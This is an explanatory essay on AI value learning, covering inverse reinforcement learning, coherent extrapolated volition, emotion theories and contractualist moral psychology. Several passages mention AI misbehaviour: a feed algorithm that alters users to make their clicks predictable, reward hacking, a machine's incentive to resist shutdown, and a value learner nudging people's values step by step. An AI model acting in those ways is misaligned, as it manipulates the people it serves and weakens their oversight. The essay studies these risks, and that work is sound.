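# Learning Human Values from the Evidence of Moral Psychology

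## What it means to learn values from evidence about people

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system use evidence to learn what people value, instead of having its designers program those values in. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. The evidence may be the choices people make, their judgements about moral cases that a researcher describes, or the way they treat one another in daily life. Researchers disagree about how a system should use this evidence. Some would use it to work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Others would stay close to the findings of moral psychology, the empirical study of how people make moral judgements and why they act on them or fail to.

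Both camps doubt that anybody can write down what people value completely enough for a powerful machine to act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers choose an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as a win, but works badly for the algorithm that selects posts on a social media platform. The designers tell it to maximize clicks, and one way to get more clicks over the long run is to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

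Russell instead proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty matters for safety because a machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to let anyone interrupt it, whereas an uncertain machine can take a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it has misjudged what the person wants. The formal result shows only that such a machine's incentive to allow the shutdown is never negative, so it could be zero.

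People are also bad at reporting their own values, which is another reason not to rely on a written list. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and those who missed the switch readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm also imagine an all-powerful genie that enforces to the letter whatever moral theory it is given. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with identical tiny minds that each experience the same blissful moment over and over.

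### Reading values off behaviour

The main technique for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a machine a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the machine learns by trial and error which behaviour scores highest. IRL starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

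Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a much smaller example. A simulated agent walks through a grid of streets looking for a meal. Over three meals, it eats twice at a Donut Store and once at a Vegetarian Cafe. The problem is to infer which it prefers.

Inferring preferences from choices requires a model of how preferences produce choices. In a common model, the agent takes action *a* with probability proportional to e^(α·EU(a)), where EU(a) is the action's expected utility and α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose an agent with only two options chooses donuts twice and the Cafe once. The model fits these choices best if donuts are worth (ln 2)/α more than the Cafe, which makes the Cafe visit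 a random slip.

The agent may instead be prone to temptation, which psychologists have long modelled with hyperbolic discounting. In this model, a reward at delay *d* counts for, say, 1/(1 + d) of its full worth. With *d* in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is only 55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days (110/32 is about 3.44, against 3.23 for 100/31), so the same person makes a patient plan and abandons it when the day comes. An agent like this that fails to foresee its own weakness sets out for the Cafe but goes into the Donut Store when it gets close. When Evans and colleagues allowed for such agents, their program calculated from the same three meals a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the Cafe.

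That is not much better than chance, and three meals are not much evidence, but the conclusion reversed while the data stayed the same. People reason similarly. In a related experiment, 120 participants who knew of earlier trips to the Cafe rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for why someone out walking ended up getting donuts.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that many pairings of a reward function with a way of making decisions predict exactly the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations does not reliably find the true pairing. For example, a person who smokes every day may value smoking, or may want to quit and keep failing. Observing more smoking does not show which explanation is right. The question of whether the data can single out one account of a person's values among those that fit equally well is called identifiability. Choosing between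 these accounts requires something beyond the behaviour, and the main proposals differ on what that should be.

### The idealised alternative

One answer is to ask what the smoker would want on reflection. An idealised procedure defines the right values as what people would want or agree to under ideal conditions, such as full information and unlimited time to think. The best-known example in AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a future superintelligent machine.

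In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision without helping him. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. A machine guided by CEV would act where these extrapolated wishes agree, weighing their strength and clarity as well as the number of people who hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

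Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) partly because he thought programmers deserve no more say than anyone else in what a machine values, and partly because their moral views are likely to be wrong. People once accepted slavery as normal, and some present practice may later look as bad. A fixed list of principles would make such errors permanent. He therefore meant CEV as a starting procedure that could replace itself if humanity turned out to want something else.

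The standing objection to CEV is that nobody can tell whether the extrapolation converges, or to what. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour the approach, list among their open questions which extrapolation method to use, whose values to feed into it and how far different people's values would converge. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay that proposes a replacement for CEV, argues that without superhuman intelligence and enormous computing power, it is very hard to be sure that a limit exists or that there is only one. Under Yudkowsky's plan, if people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, the young system would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. This limits the damage but leaves the machine with no values to act on.

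*Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to a deeper assumption, that a hypothetical, idealised humanity reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. A defender of CEV can reply that it is meant for programmers who don't know the outcome, since those who did could write it in themselves. That is fair, but it leaves anyone who has to build or check such a system with no known answer to compare its results with.

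### Prior, training data or definition

The empirical proposal starts from what studies show about human judgement, emotion and cooperation. Its supporters do not all mean the same thing by this. A value learner can use a finding about people as a prior, as training data or as a definition of "human values", and a finding strong enough for one of these uses may be far too weak for another.

A prior is what a learning system assumes about human values before it sees any data. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) want the neuropsychology of human values, including the drives people share with other mammals, to shape the prior of a system that learns by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A better prior should let the system learn from fewer examples, and if the system is already acting in the world, faster learning means fewer harmful mistakes.

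This looks like the least demanding use, since later data can correct a poor first guess. Often they can. But a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero can never recover, and Russell's own result that a preference-learning robot is no worse than useless depends on assumptions about what its prior covers and how biased it is. Identifiability causes further trouble. For two accounts of a person's values, r₁ and r₂, Bayes' rule gives

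P(r₁ | data) / P(r₂ | data) = [P(data | r₁) / P(data | r₂)] × [P(r₁) / P(r₂)].

If both accounts predict the same behaviour, the first ratio on the right equals 1 however much data comes in, so the system's odds never change. The psychology in the prior therefore has the most influence in cases like the smoker's, where observation will never correct it. This is a good reason to replicate the key findings before anyone builds on them, as Sarma and colleagues want researchers to do.

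Using findings as training data is an older idea. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1982 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good for a machine that would form general theories from discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people called ethical. Muehlhauser and Helm consider this unsafe for a very powerful machine, which might learn the wrong lesson from a coincidence in the examples. They illustrate the risk with a much-repeated story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were all taken on a sunny day.

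Training on human judgements has nevertheless become ordinary practice. The current methods listed in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences, and Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to generate the feedback. The old worry applies to both, because a model must still generalise from a finite set of examples or principles to situations it never met in training. Using judgements this way requires a sound sample, not a true theory of the mind. Whether the sample is sound depends on who answered, which cases they saw, and whether they would answer the same way next month. The system also learns the mistakes in the answers, because it has no independent way to tell them from values.

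The most ambitious use of this evidence is to define human values. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that neither IRL nor extrapolation proposals have adequately defined what they want a machine to learn. He suggests that values are concepts to which the brain has attached good or bad feelings, as a record of which situations have led to reward. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* instead defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have as a social species.

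A wrong definition of values is worse than a wrong prior, because more data only brings the system closer to the wrong target, and no test that relies on the definition can expose the mistake. Sotala's proposal shows how much the choice of definition can matter. Brain research distinguishes liking something from wanting it, and he builds mainly on liking, because a craving that brings no enjoyment looks more like a compulsion than a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Experiments can establish that liking and wanting can occur separately, but not which of them a machine should serve. In Großmann's terms, finding out what people want is an epistemic problem and choosing the target is a normative one. Whether facts about what people value can ever settle what a machine ought to do is a separate dispute.

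The evolutionary essay concedes that much of its field might be called "plausible just-so-hypotheses", but argues that a definition only has to specify the target and research can fill in the details later. One commenter objected that ambition and the urge to dominate are evolved human values too, and that nobody should want those in a powerful machine. The essay also ends up closer to CEV than it began, so a little idealisation seems hard to avoid. People evolved to love sugar and fat, and the essay proposes that when such tastes harm them, the machine should discuss with them what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.

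### What moral psychology studies

*Empirical Work in Moral Psychology* (May, 2012) describes the field as the study of how people form moral judgements, how those judgements influence behaviour, and what ultimately motivates kind or malicious action. Much of its evidence comes from vignettes, which are short cases that participants judge. In the most famous one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. About four-fifths of participants approve of pulling the lever, according to *Small-scale utilitarianism*. If the bystander must instead push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley, only about half approve, although the number of deaths is the same. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas of this type for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made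 in 42 countries*. They found the same qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied widely.

Psychologists explain such results in rival ways. On the intuition-first view, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made prominent, a verdict arrives suddenly with a feeling of right or wrong, and people mostly find their reasons afterwards. Dual-process theory holds that fast emotional responses compete with slower reasoning, and that pushing a man provokes an emotional response that pulling a lever does not. Its proponents Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, limit the model to judgements about harm and grant that the line between emotion and cognition is somewhat artificial. Moral foundations theory is about the content of morality more than the mental process. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and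 *Separate and unequal* describes its current version, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Morality as cooperation derives seven kinds of moral rule from recurring problems of living together: help your family, be loyal to your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide things fairly and respect property. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* says it covers more than moral foundations theory but neglects disgust, which the purity foundation covers. The choice among these theories has practical consequences. For instance, if the intuition-first view is right, the reasons people give for their verdicts are poor training data.

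Someone who wants to build a value learner on this evidence must therefore first choose a theory of how values arise from emotion and evolution, and of how people reach moral judgements. They then need to collect judgements, observe social behaviour, and check whether the findings replicate and hold across cultures. It makes sense to fit a model of values to people's choices, and to test whether each person's judgements are stable over time, only after those checks. The builder must also decide which judgements an AI should follow, since people disagree and sometimes judge badly. Simulated societies of interacting agents can suggest further hypotheses about how values work in groups, but the simulations need checking against data from real people. The last step is to train an AI system on human moral judgements and test what it has learned.

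## Choosing a starting theory: emotions and evolution

A value learner begins with assumptions about what people might value, whether or not its builders chose them. Three proposals take those assumptions from the biology of emotion and from evolution. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay would start from the emotions humans share with other mammals. Kaj Sotala starts from how brains learn from reward. Roger Dearnaley, who posted *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* on the forum LessWrong on 23 December 2025, would define human values as products of evolution and leave the details to later research.

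### Emotions that humans share with other mammals

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) informally divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. The cultural part is enormous, but Sarma and Hay think a machine could learn much of it later from books, films and the internet, much as children learn their culture's food customs without living through its history. The machine would need only the mammalian part from the start.

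"Learning Human Values from the Evidence of Moral Psychology" relies partly on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who spent decades stimulating and damaging animal brains to find the circuits behind emotional behaviour. Panksepp described seven systems and capitalised their names to distinguish them from the everyday words. SEEKING drives exploration and activates the other systems. RAGE makes an animal attack a particular threat or obstacle, while FEAR makes it freeze and then flee. LUST produces courtship and mating, and CARE produces tenderness, especially towards offspring. PANIC/GRIEF produces the pain of separation that sends a young animal back to its parent. PLAY produces the rough-and-tumble in which young mammals practise social life. The circuits lie mostly below the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which varies much more between species.

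Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that serves the family pet for dinner. The robot correctly works out that the pet is nutritious but misses that the family loves it. A robot that expects people to form CARE bonds, including with animals, would have some reason to hesitate.

They also answer the worry that the values of different cultures contradict one another. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures involve incompatible demands that rest on compatible mammalian values. For example, if one friend wants Indian food for the spice and another wants Italian for the noodles, Thai food suits both. Some conflicts probably are like this, but people can also be in conflict because they share a motive, as when two men both want to lead the same village.

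A bigger problem is that the paper conflates two uses of the mammalian list. Sometimes the list is a prior about people, which the machine corrects as it observes them. At other times it is the machine's own "goal structure", and Sarma and Hay describe the behaviour they want as mammalian values merged with AI cognition. A prior that people feel RAGE may help a machine calm them down, but giving the machine RAGE of its own is much more alarming and doesn't fit Russell's principle that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.

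### What a prior saves and what it costs

Sarma and Hay give no calculation of how many examples a better prior would save, but a small one shows what is at stake.

A robot joins a household that keeps a rabbit, which is either a companion or livestock. Every evening the robot watches how the family treats it. Suppose that what it sees is always twice as likely under the true explanation as under the false one, and that the robot must be 99 per cent sure before it acts. That means odds of 99 to 1. Each evening doubles the odds on the truth, so the robot needs the smallest number of evenings *n* for which

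(starting odds on the truth) × 2ⁿ ≥ 99.

| Robot's starting confidence that the rabbit is a companion | Evenings needed if it is a companion | Evenings needed if it is livestock |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (odds 1 to 1) | 7 | 7 |
| 90 per cent (odds 9 to 1) | 4 | 10 |
| 99 per cent (odds 99 to 1) | 0 | 14 |

With the 90 per cent prior, the robot needs three fewer evenings in a home that loves its rabbit and three more on a farm. Over many households, the prior saves time only if it is right more often than wrong. Real families would mislead the robot on some evenings, because busy people ignore pets they love, and every count above zero would go up.

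The 99 per cent prior is worse than the table suggests. A robot that starts out 99 per cent sure has already met its threshold, so on the farm it would act on its mistake at once instead of waiting the 14 evenings. That does little damage there, because the farmer can overrule a robot that refuses to cook the rabbit. But a robot that started out 99 per cent sure the animal was livestock would cook somebody's pet on the first night, and that can't be undone. So being right on average is not enough to reduce harm. A prior should lean towards the mistake that people can undo, and it should leave enough doubt for the robot to keep gathering evidence.

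Sarma and Hay also note that on a farm one animal may be both friend and food. The robot in this example has no hypothesis that allows an animal to be both, and observing more evenings won't add one.

### Adding simulated animals

In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) pair the mammalian prior with a second line of research that starts from very simple brains. They want realistic simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans* (302 neurons), the fruit fly (about 100,000) and the zebrafish (about 10 million), in which the simulated nervous system would move a simulated body around a virtual environment. OpenWorm, an open-science project, was already connecting the worm's simulated neurons to its simulated muscles.

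Researchers could then give simulated animals the tests that they give AI agents. One tests for reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what the reward was for. Sarma and colleagues regard addiction as the animal version. They suggest comparing how prone different species are to it, then giving the simulated animals components that no real animal has, to see whether these reduce the risk. On the psychological side, they offer a second way to divide human values: reward systems common to all mammals, human-specific elaborations such as storytelling and gift giving, and the results of deliberation and culture.

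The plan's weak point is how much a worm differs from a mammal that can grieve. Sarma and colleagues reply that insects have many of the same chemical motivational systems as mammals, and that some brain centres for movement are common to all vertebrates. However, Adolphs (2026) argues in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* that the circuits a larval zebrafish uses to hunt are too simple to count as an emotion. They produce bouts of swimming in response to a few specific movements of the prey, whereas fear has many possible causes and can lead an animal to hide, run or fight. Flies are more promising, because feedback loops in their brains may keep them aggressive or ready to mate for some time. A simulated fly might therefore show how a motive persists, but it is unlikely to reveal much about CARE or GRIEF.

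### Are the seven emotions innate?

Panksepp held that his seven systems exist in nature and are not inventions of the human mind. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees. According to her theory of constructed emotion, which *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) summarises, the brain makes an emotion by using concepts learned from experience and culture to interpret sensations from the body and the outside world.

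*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) collects the evidence for Panksepp's side. In one demonstration, 16 graduate students each watched two rats for half an hour. One rat had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had undergone only sham surgery. Twelve students mistook the intact rat for the one without a cortex, mostly because the damaged rat seemed livelier and more curious. In people with Parkinson's disease, electrical stimulation deep in the brain has occasionally caused laughter along with real amusement, whereas stimulating the cortex mostly produces sensations, movements and memories. White concludes that emotion arises below the cortex and that the cortex mainly restrains it.

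This is good evidence that emotional behaviour can occur without a cortex, but much weaker evidence that there are seven emotions. White takes the seven as established. Adolphs agrees that emotional states depend on deep brain structures, but doubts that the brain's reward system, the core of SEEKING, is an emotion. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the idea of a few basic emotions and would classify emotions by the particular reward or punishment involved and by what the person can do about it.

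Barrett's side relies more on differences between cultures. *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* (Lindquist, 2026) contrasts Western anger, which typically involves a blocked goal and an urge to assert oneself, with Japanese anger, which involves damaged harmony and a wish to repair the relationship. Anger is associated with inflammation in the Western samples but not in the Japanese ones. Lindquist expects only two features of emotion to come from how brains work in general, how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is and how much it stirs a person up, and expects people to learn the rest from those around them.

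The dispute is unsettled, but some researchers now think the two camps are partly addressing different questions. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret, 2025) argues that theories of basic emotions mainly concern how bodily responses evolved, while Barrett's theory mainly concerns what causes feelings. It adds that evidence about the evolutionary basis is still limited on both sides. Adolphs distinguishes emotional states, which depend on structures below the cortex, from concepts of emotion, which depend on the cortex. A patient known as S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain, handled snakes and spiders without apparent fear, yet had no trouble describing what frightens people and how they react. Adolphs thinks Barrett's theory explains the concepts but not the states. Lindquist would be unlikely to accept that division, because in her account the concepts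 help produce the feelings and the behaviour.

If Panksepp is right, Sarma and Hay's machine can start with seven universal motives and use its observations to learn what triggers each one in a given person. If Barrett is right, the universal part of the prior shrinks to pleasantness and arousal. In that case, a machine with a strong prior that every angry person wants to win would start with the odds against the truth in Japan, as the robot did on the farm. If Adolphs's division is right, the prior would help predict who runs away from what, but it would help less with moral judgements, which people express in concepts. Builders who can't tell which theory is right could set the prior somewhere in between. In the rabbit example, averaging a 90 per cent prior with a 10 per cent one gives 50 per cent, and the robot again needs seven evenings.

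### Values as feelings attached to concepts

Sotala's definition depends less on this dispute because it requires that people have concepts and feel good or bad about them, and Lindquist accepts both claims.

The argument starts from a problem that evolution had to solve. Natural selection favours whatever increases an animal's descendants, but no animal can observe its own lifetime fitness and act on it. It can feel hunger, pain and sweetness. Sotala borrows a formal account of this from the computer scientist Satinder Singh and colleagues. An agent with reward function *r* lives in an environment *e*, drawn from a range of environments *E*, and its life produces a history *h*. A fitness function *F* gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness across the environments:

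r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h) | r, e ~ E].

Evolution should push animals towards reward functions close to *r\**. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, agents could do nothing to improve their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded them for learning simple behaviours in that "childhood", because they needed those behaviours later. This may be why children enjoy play for its own sake.

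In this theory, a reward is what the agent gets at a given moment, while the value of a situation is the total future reward it can expect from there. If a meal is worth 10 and each step of delay takes off a tenth, being one step from the meal is worth 9 and being two steps away is worth 8.1. In Sotala's account, the feelings attached to a concept partly record such estimates and can spread to other concepts. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later start avoiding people who might suggest one. Some concepts lose their appeal when the original reward disappears, but others stay appealing, and people then value them for their own sake.

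Rats can want something before they learn that they like it. They normally dislike very salty water, but when researchers deprived them of salt, they began to want it before they had tasted it in that state and found that they now liked it. This gap between wanting and liking makes it harder for a system to learn values by watching what people do. In a test for young children, the child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds understand the rule but often still point at the tray with five treats, and so get the two on the other. A system that assumed their choices matched their preferences would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

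A value learner built on Sotala's definition would learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to their concepts, and rank outcomes accordingly. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find life there, and so how much they would come to value it. Because people can come to value many things once they are used to them, Sotala also requires the learner to judge its own actions by the person's present values. For example, it may not rewrite a person's brain to make them happier if they object.

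But Sotala would let the machine nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided that the change is acceptable by their present values. This is uncomfortably close to Russell's example of the algorithm that makes its users more predictable. Each nudge changes the values by which a person judges the next one, so they could consent to every step and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start.

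Sotala acknowledges that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, as when a smoker who wants to quit keeps smoking. Sotala adds that the theory would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

### Evolution as the definition

The evolved preferences that Dearnaley counts as human values include both selfish wants, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town, and the compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that the money belongs to others.

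In this view, evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, meaning that some pairs are left unranked. For example, nearly everyone ranks human extinction below both a society that puts individual freedom first and a society that puts group cohesion first. But people disagree about which society is better, so the shared intuitions do not rank those two. Two of the six possible strict orderings of these three futures fit the intuitions, and a machine could follow either one and still count as aligned.

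Dearnaley sees this as an advantage, since it leaves societies free to differ. Some apparent disagreements may also turn out to be conditional values. For instance, people who grow up in dangerous times might consistently put more weight on cohesion, and the definition would then include that rule. A commenter on the essay replied that a value should at least allow someone to make a decision. The objection is fair, because the definition leaves open most of the choices people argue about. The definition works best as a list of things never to do. Dearnaley also infers from it that, because extinction is permanent, a machine should avoid irreversible choices in general.

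Dearnaley adds a theory of error to the other two proposals. In Sotala's formula, the best reward function depends on the range of environments *E*. When the environment changes faster than people can evolve, a reward that used to help them can start to harm them. Evolutionary psychologists call this mismatch, and the love of sugar and fat is an example.

Mismatch alone isn't enough to identify the errors, though. *Evolutionary Psychology*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes a couple who meet in a bar and use a condom, so the desires that once led to offspring now lead to none. This is as clear a mismatch as a taste for sugar, yet few people would want a machine to correct it. The difference is that most people, on reflection, endorse contraception but not diabetes. Dearnaley accepts that evolutionary psychology doesn't determine which mismatched values to respect, so his proposal relies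 on people's reflection for that.

### Dominance and tribalism

Dearnaley answers the same commenter's objection about ambition and dominance by agreeing that an AI with human drives would be dangerous. In his proposal, the machine has no ambitions of its own and serves human ends, much as a dam serves the beavers that built it. In *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a follow-up from May 2026, he turns this idea into first-person statements for training an AI. He writes that "humans are not aligned to other humans", so an aligned machine would have to be more like a saint than an ordinary person.

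This deals with dominance in the machine, but people still want to dominate one another, and the machine has to decide how much weight to give that desire. Dearnaley relies on the evolved sense of fairness, which researchers have also documented in other social primates. By that standard, every member of the group counts, and because trade now connects the whole world, the group includes everyone.

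The commenter thought this was too quick, because concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development, and someone who derives values from evolution is more likely to arrive at "my tribe". Dearnaley conceded the point for life on the savannah, but argued that in a world of nuclear-armed alliances, intelligent people should treat the whole species as their tribe. The commenter replied that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other right now.

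Dearnaley's advice seems right, but it comes from thinking about consequences more than from any evolved feeling about strangers. He says that reflection is itself an evolved ability. But a definition that includes both the tribal instinct and the reflection that overrules it can justify either answer.

Sarma and Hay face the same problem, because Panksepp's list includes RAGE, which they mention can bring feelings of triumph when it leads to victory. So does Sotala, since many people attach good feelings to the concept of humiliating a rival. Some philosophers go further and treat the evolutionary origin of our values as a reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad (2024) examine this argument in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

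## Choosing a starting theory: how people reach moral judgements

A machine that knew what everyone wanted would still have to decide what to do when those wants conflict. One way to teach it to decide is to collect people's verdicts on many cases and train it to match them. But verdicts go out of date. Early in the COVID pandemic, many people accepted broad rules such as isolating completely or always wearing a mask. They soon made exceptions, such as seeing a small group of friends or taking a sip of water on a plane. A system trained on the early verdicts would have missed these exceptions, but one that copied how people reason about such rules might have worked out some of them.

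The main proposal for copying the process is resource-rational contractualism (RRC). Contractualism is the philosophical view that right and wrong depend on what the affected people would agree to. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that people also aim for such agreements in their ordinary moral thinking. People seldom have time to negotiate, so they use shortcuts that approximate the result with less effort.

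RRC combines both approaches to value learning. Its evidence comes from experiments on ordinary people, but its standard is an ideal agreement that they hardly ever reach. Like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it therefore relies on an answer that is hard to check. However, a machine that guesses what a neighbour would agree to can often ask the neighbour afterwards.

### The ideal agreement

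RRC needs some account of what rational people would agree to, and its supporters usually borrow one from the mathematician John Nash. Suppose that *n* people are considering an arrangement *x*. Write Δuᵢ(x) for person *i*'s utility gain, meaning how much better off that person would be than with no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the arrangement with the largest product of gains:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x).

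In an example from Levine and colleagues, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. If the first person gets *t* tokens, the product of their gains in dollars is t × 2(10 − t), which is largest at t = 5, an equal split of the tokens. The first person then gains $5 and the second $10. The total falls to $15, but both are better off than without a deal. The 2 doesn't affect the split, because it doubles every possible product.

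Bargaining power affects the split. Suppose two people can share $100, but the first would get $40 even without a deal. If x is the first person's share, Nash's solution now maximizes (x − 40)(100 − x), which gives the first person $70. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people who produce something together divide it roughly as Nash's solution predicts and call the result fair. Le Pargneux (2025) explains in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* that some evolutionary models also lead to this product.

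### Cheaper ways to get there

People can save effort by imagining a negotiation or by reusing the result of an old one. They can also make agreements that cover more than the current case, so they don't have to start again next time. RRC combines these two ways of saving effort.

| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | Someone imagines the negotiation | Someone reuses an old result |
|---|---|---|---|
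| One case | Neighbours discuss a late party | Virtual bargaining: "Would she agree if I could ask her?" | Precedent: "She agreed last time" |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health agency decides how to share scarce treatment | Implied valuation: "Will he feel that I care too little about him?" | Weighting everyone equally by default |
| A rule for many cases | A parliament passes a law | Universalisation: "What if everyone felt free to do that?" | A cached rule: "Leave other people's property alone" |

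Actual bargaining is the most accurate method and takes the most effort. Applying a cached rule takes the least, since people can do it without thinking about other people's minds or even about consequences. But the rule has to be general enough to be worth remembering. Levine and colleagues give the example of a rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on 7 May, which is never wrong but almost never useful. Any rule general enough to be useful will sometimes give the wrong answer, so people need a way to notice when it does.

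### Would the neighbour agree?

Virtual bargaining is one way of noticing when a rule should be overridden. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested it with a story in which a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. Each of 360 online participants saw either one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or a version in which Hank had to comply to save his son's life. They then judged ten requests, ranging from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Another 100 people estimated how much money an owner would want before allowing each kind of damage.

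More participants approved when the stranger offered more, and fewer approved when the owner would want more compensation. A strict rule against touching other people's property doesn't predict either effect. Virtual bargaining predicts both, but adding up gains and losses does too, so Levine and colleagues also asked how much of the money Hank owed his neighbour. A large group said half, whatever the damage, while many others chose a sum close to the compensation the owner would have wanted.

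A second study made it harder to explain this as general kindness. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger whose name he had picked from the phone book. He had just read about Carol, whose house somebody had repainted by mistake. Someone who wanted to do the most good would probably have Hank take the money and give it to charity, but only about 2 per cent of the 163 participants chose this. Someone who felt sorry for people with repainted houses would treat Steve and Carol alike. Yet 42 per cent wanted Hank to accept the offer and pay only Steve, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol. The obvious difference between the two is that Hank needs Steve's agreement.

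This is good evidence that some people use virtual bargaining. But another 42 per cent said Hank should refuse, and about 60 per cent of participants in the first study had rejected every request they saw. Someone using these answers would learn little about values from the people who always said no, because their answers don't show how much a mailbox or a lawn matters to them.

The first study also suggests how a machine might guess what an absent person would accept. Most people care little about the colour of their mailbox, but someone whose grandfather carved it may care a lot. Levine and colleagues therefore assumed that participants had a fairly demanding neighbour in mind, one who would want more compensation than 90 per cent of owners, though their results did not depend on the exact figure. A machine should probably be at least as cautious, because it can do the most harm to the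 neighbour who minds most.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Virtual bargaining works when an action affects a few people whom one could imagine asking. It is less helpful with overfishing or not voting, where one person's choice makes almost no difference. In such cases people often ask what would happen if everyone did the same, which psychologists call universalisation. Taken literally, this test would make it wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone were one. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, therefore propose that people imagine everyone feeling *free* to do it. This version allows people to become dentists, because most people who are free to do so don't want to.

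Their main experiment used a story about 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, there will be no fish left by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he will do no harm. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, all 19 would like to use the hook but hold back because they worry about the lake. Across this story and four similar ones, with 608 participants, 76 per cent approved of John's action in the first version and 44 per cent in the second.

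The consequences of John's action are the same in both versions. What differs is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, *nᵢ*. Levine and colleagues use it to predict the probability that a participant approves:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

U(0) is everyone's total utility if nobody acts, and U(nᵢ) is the total if all the interested people do. τ sets how strongly the difference between these totals affects the judgement, and β sets how readily people approve when there is little difference. When so many people are interested that they would empty the lake, U(nᵢ) is far below U(0), and the probability of approval drops.

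Participants might instead have taken the 19 people holding back as a sign that the town disapproved of the hook. To test this, Levine and colleagues kept the others' refusal the same and varied only whether heavy use of the hook would destroy the fish. Approval was 93 per cent when the fish would survive and 51 per cent when they would not. In another version, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use an engine oil that would kill the fish if everybody used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, but approval still fell from 71 to 42 per cent when the fishermen were interested in the oil too. People were thinking about everyone at the lake, not just about whether John would defeat his own purpose.

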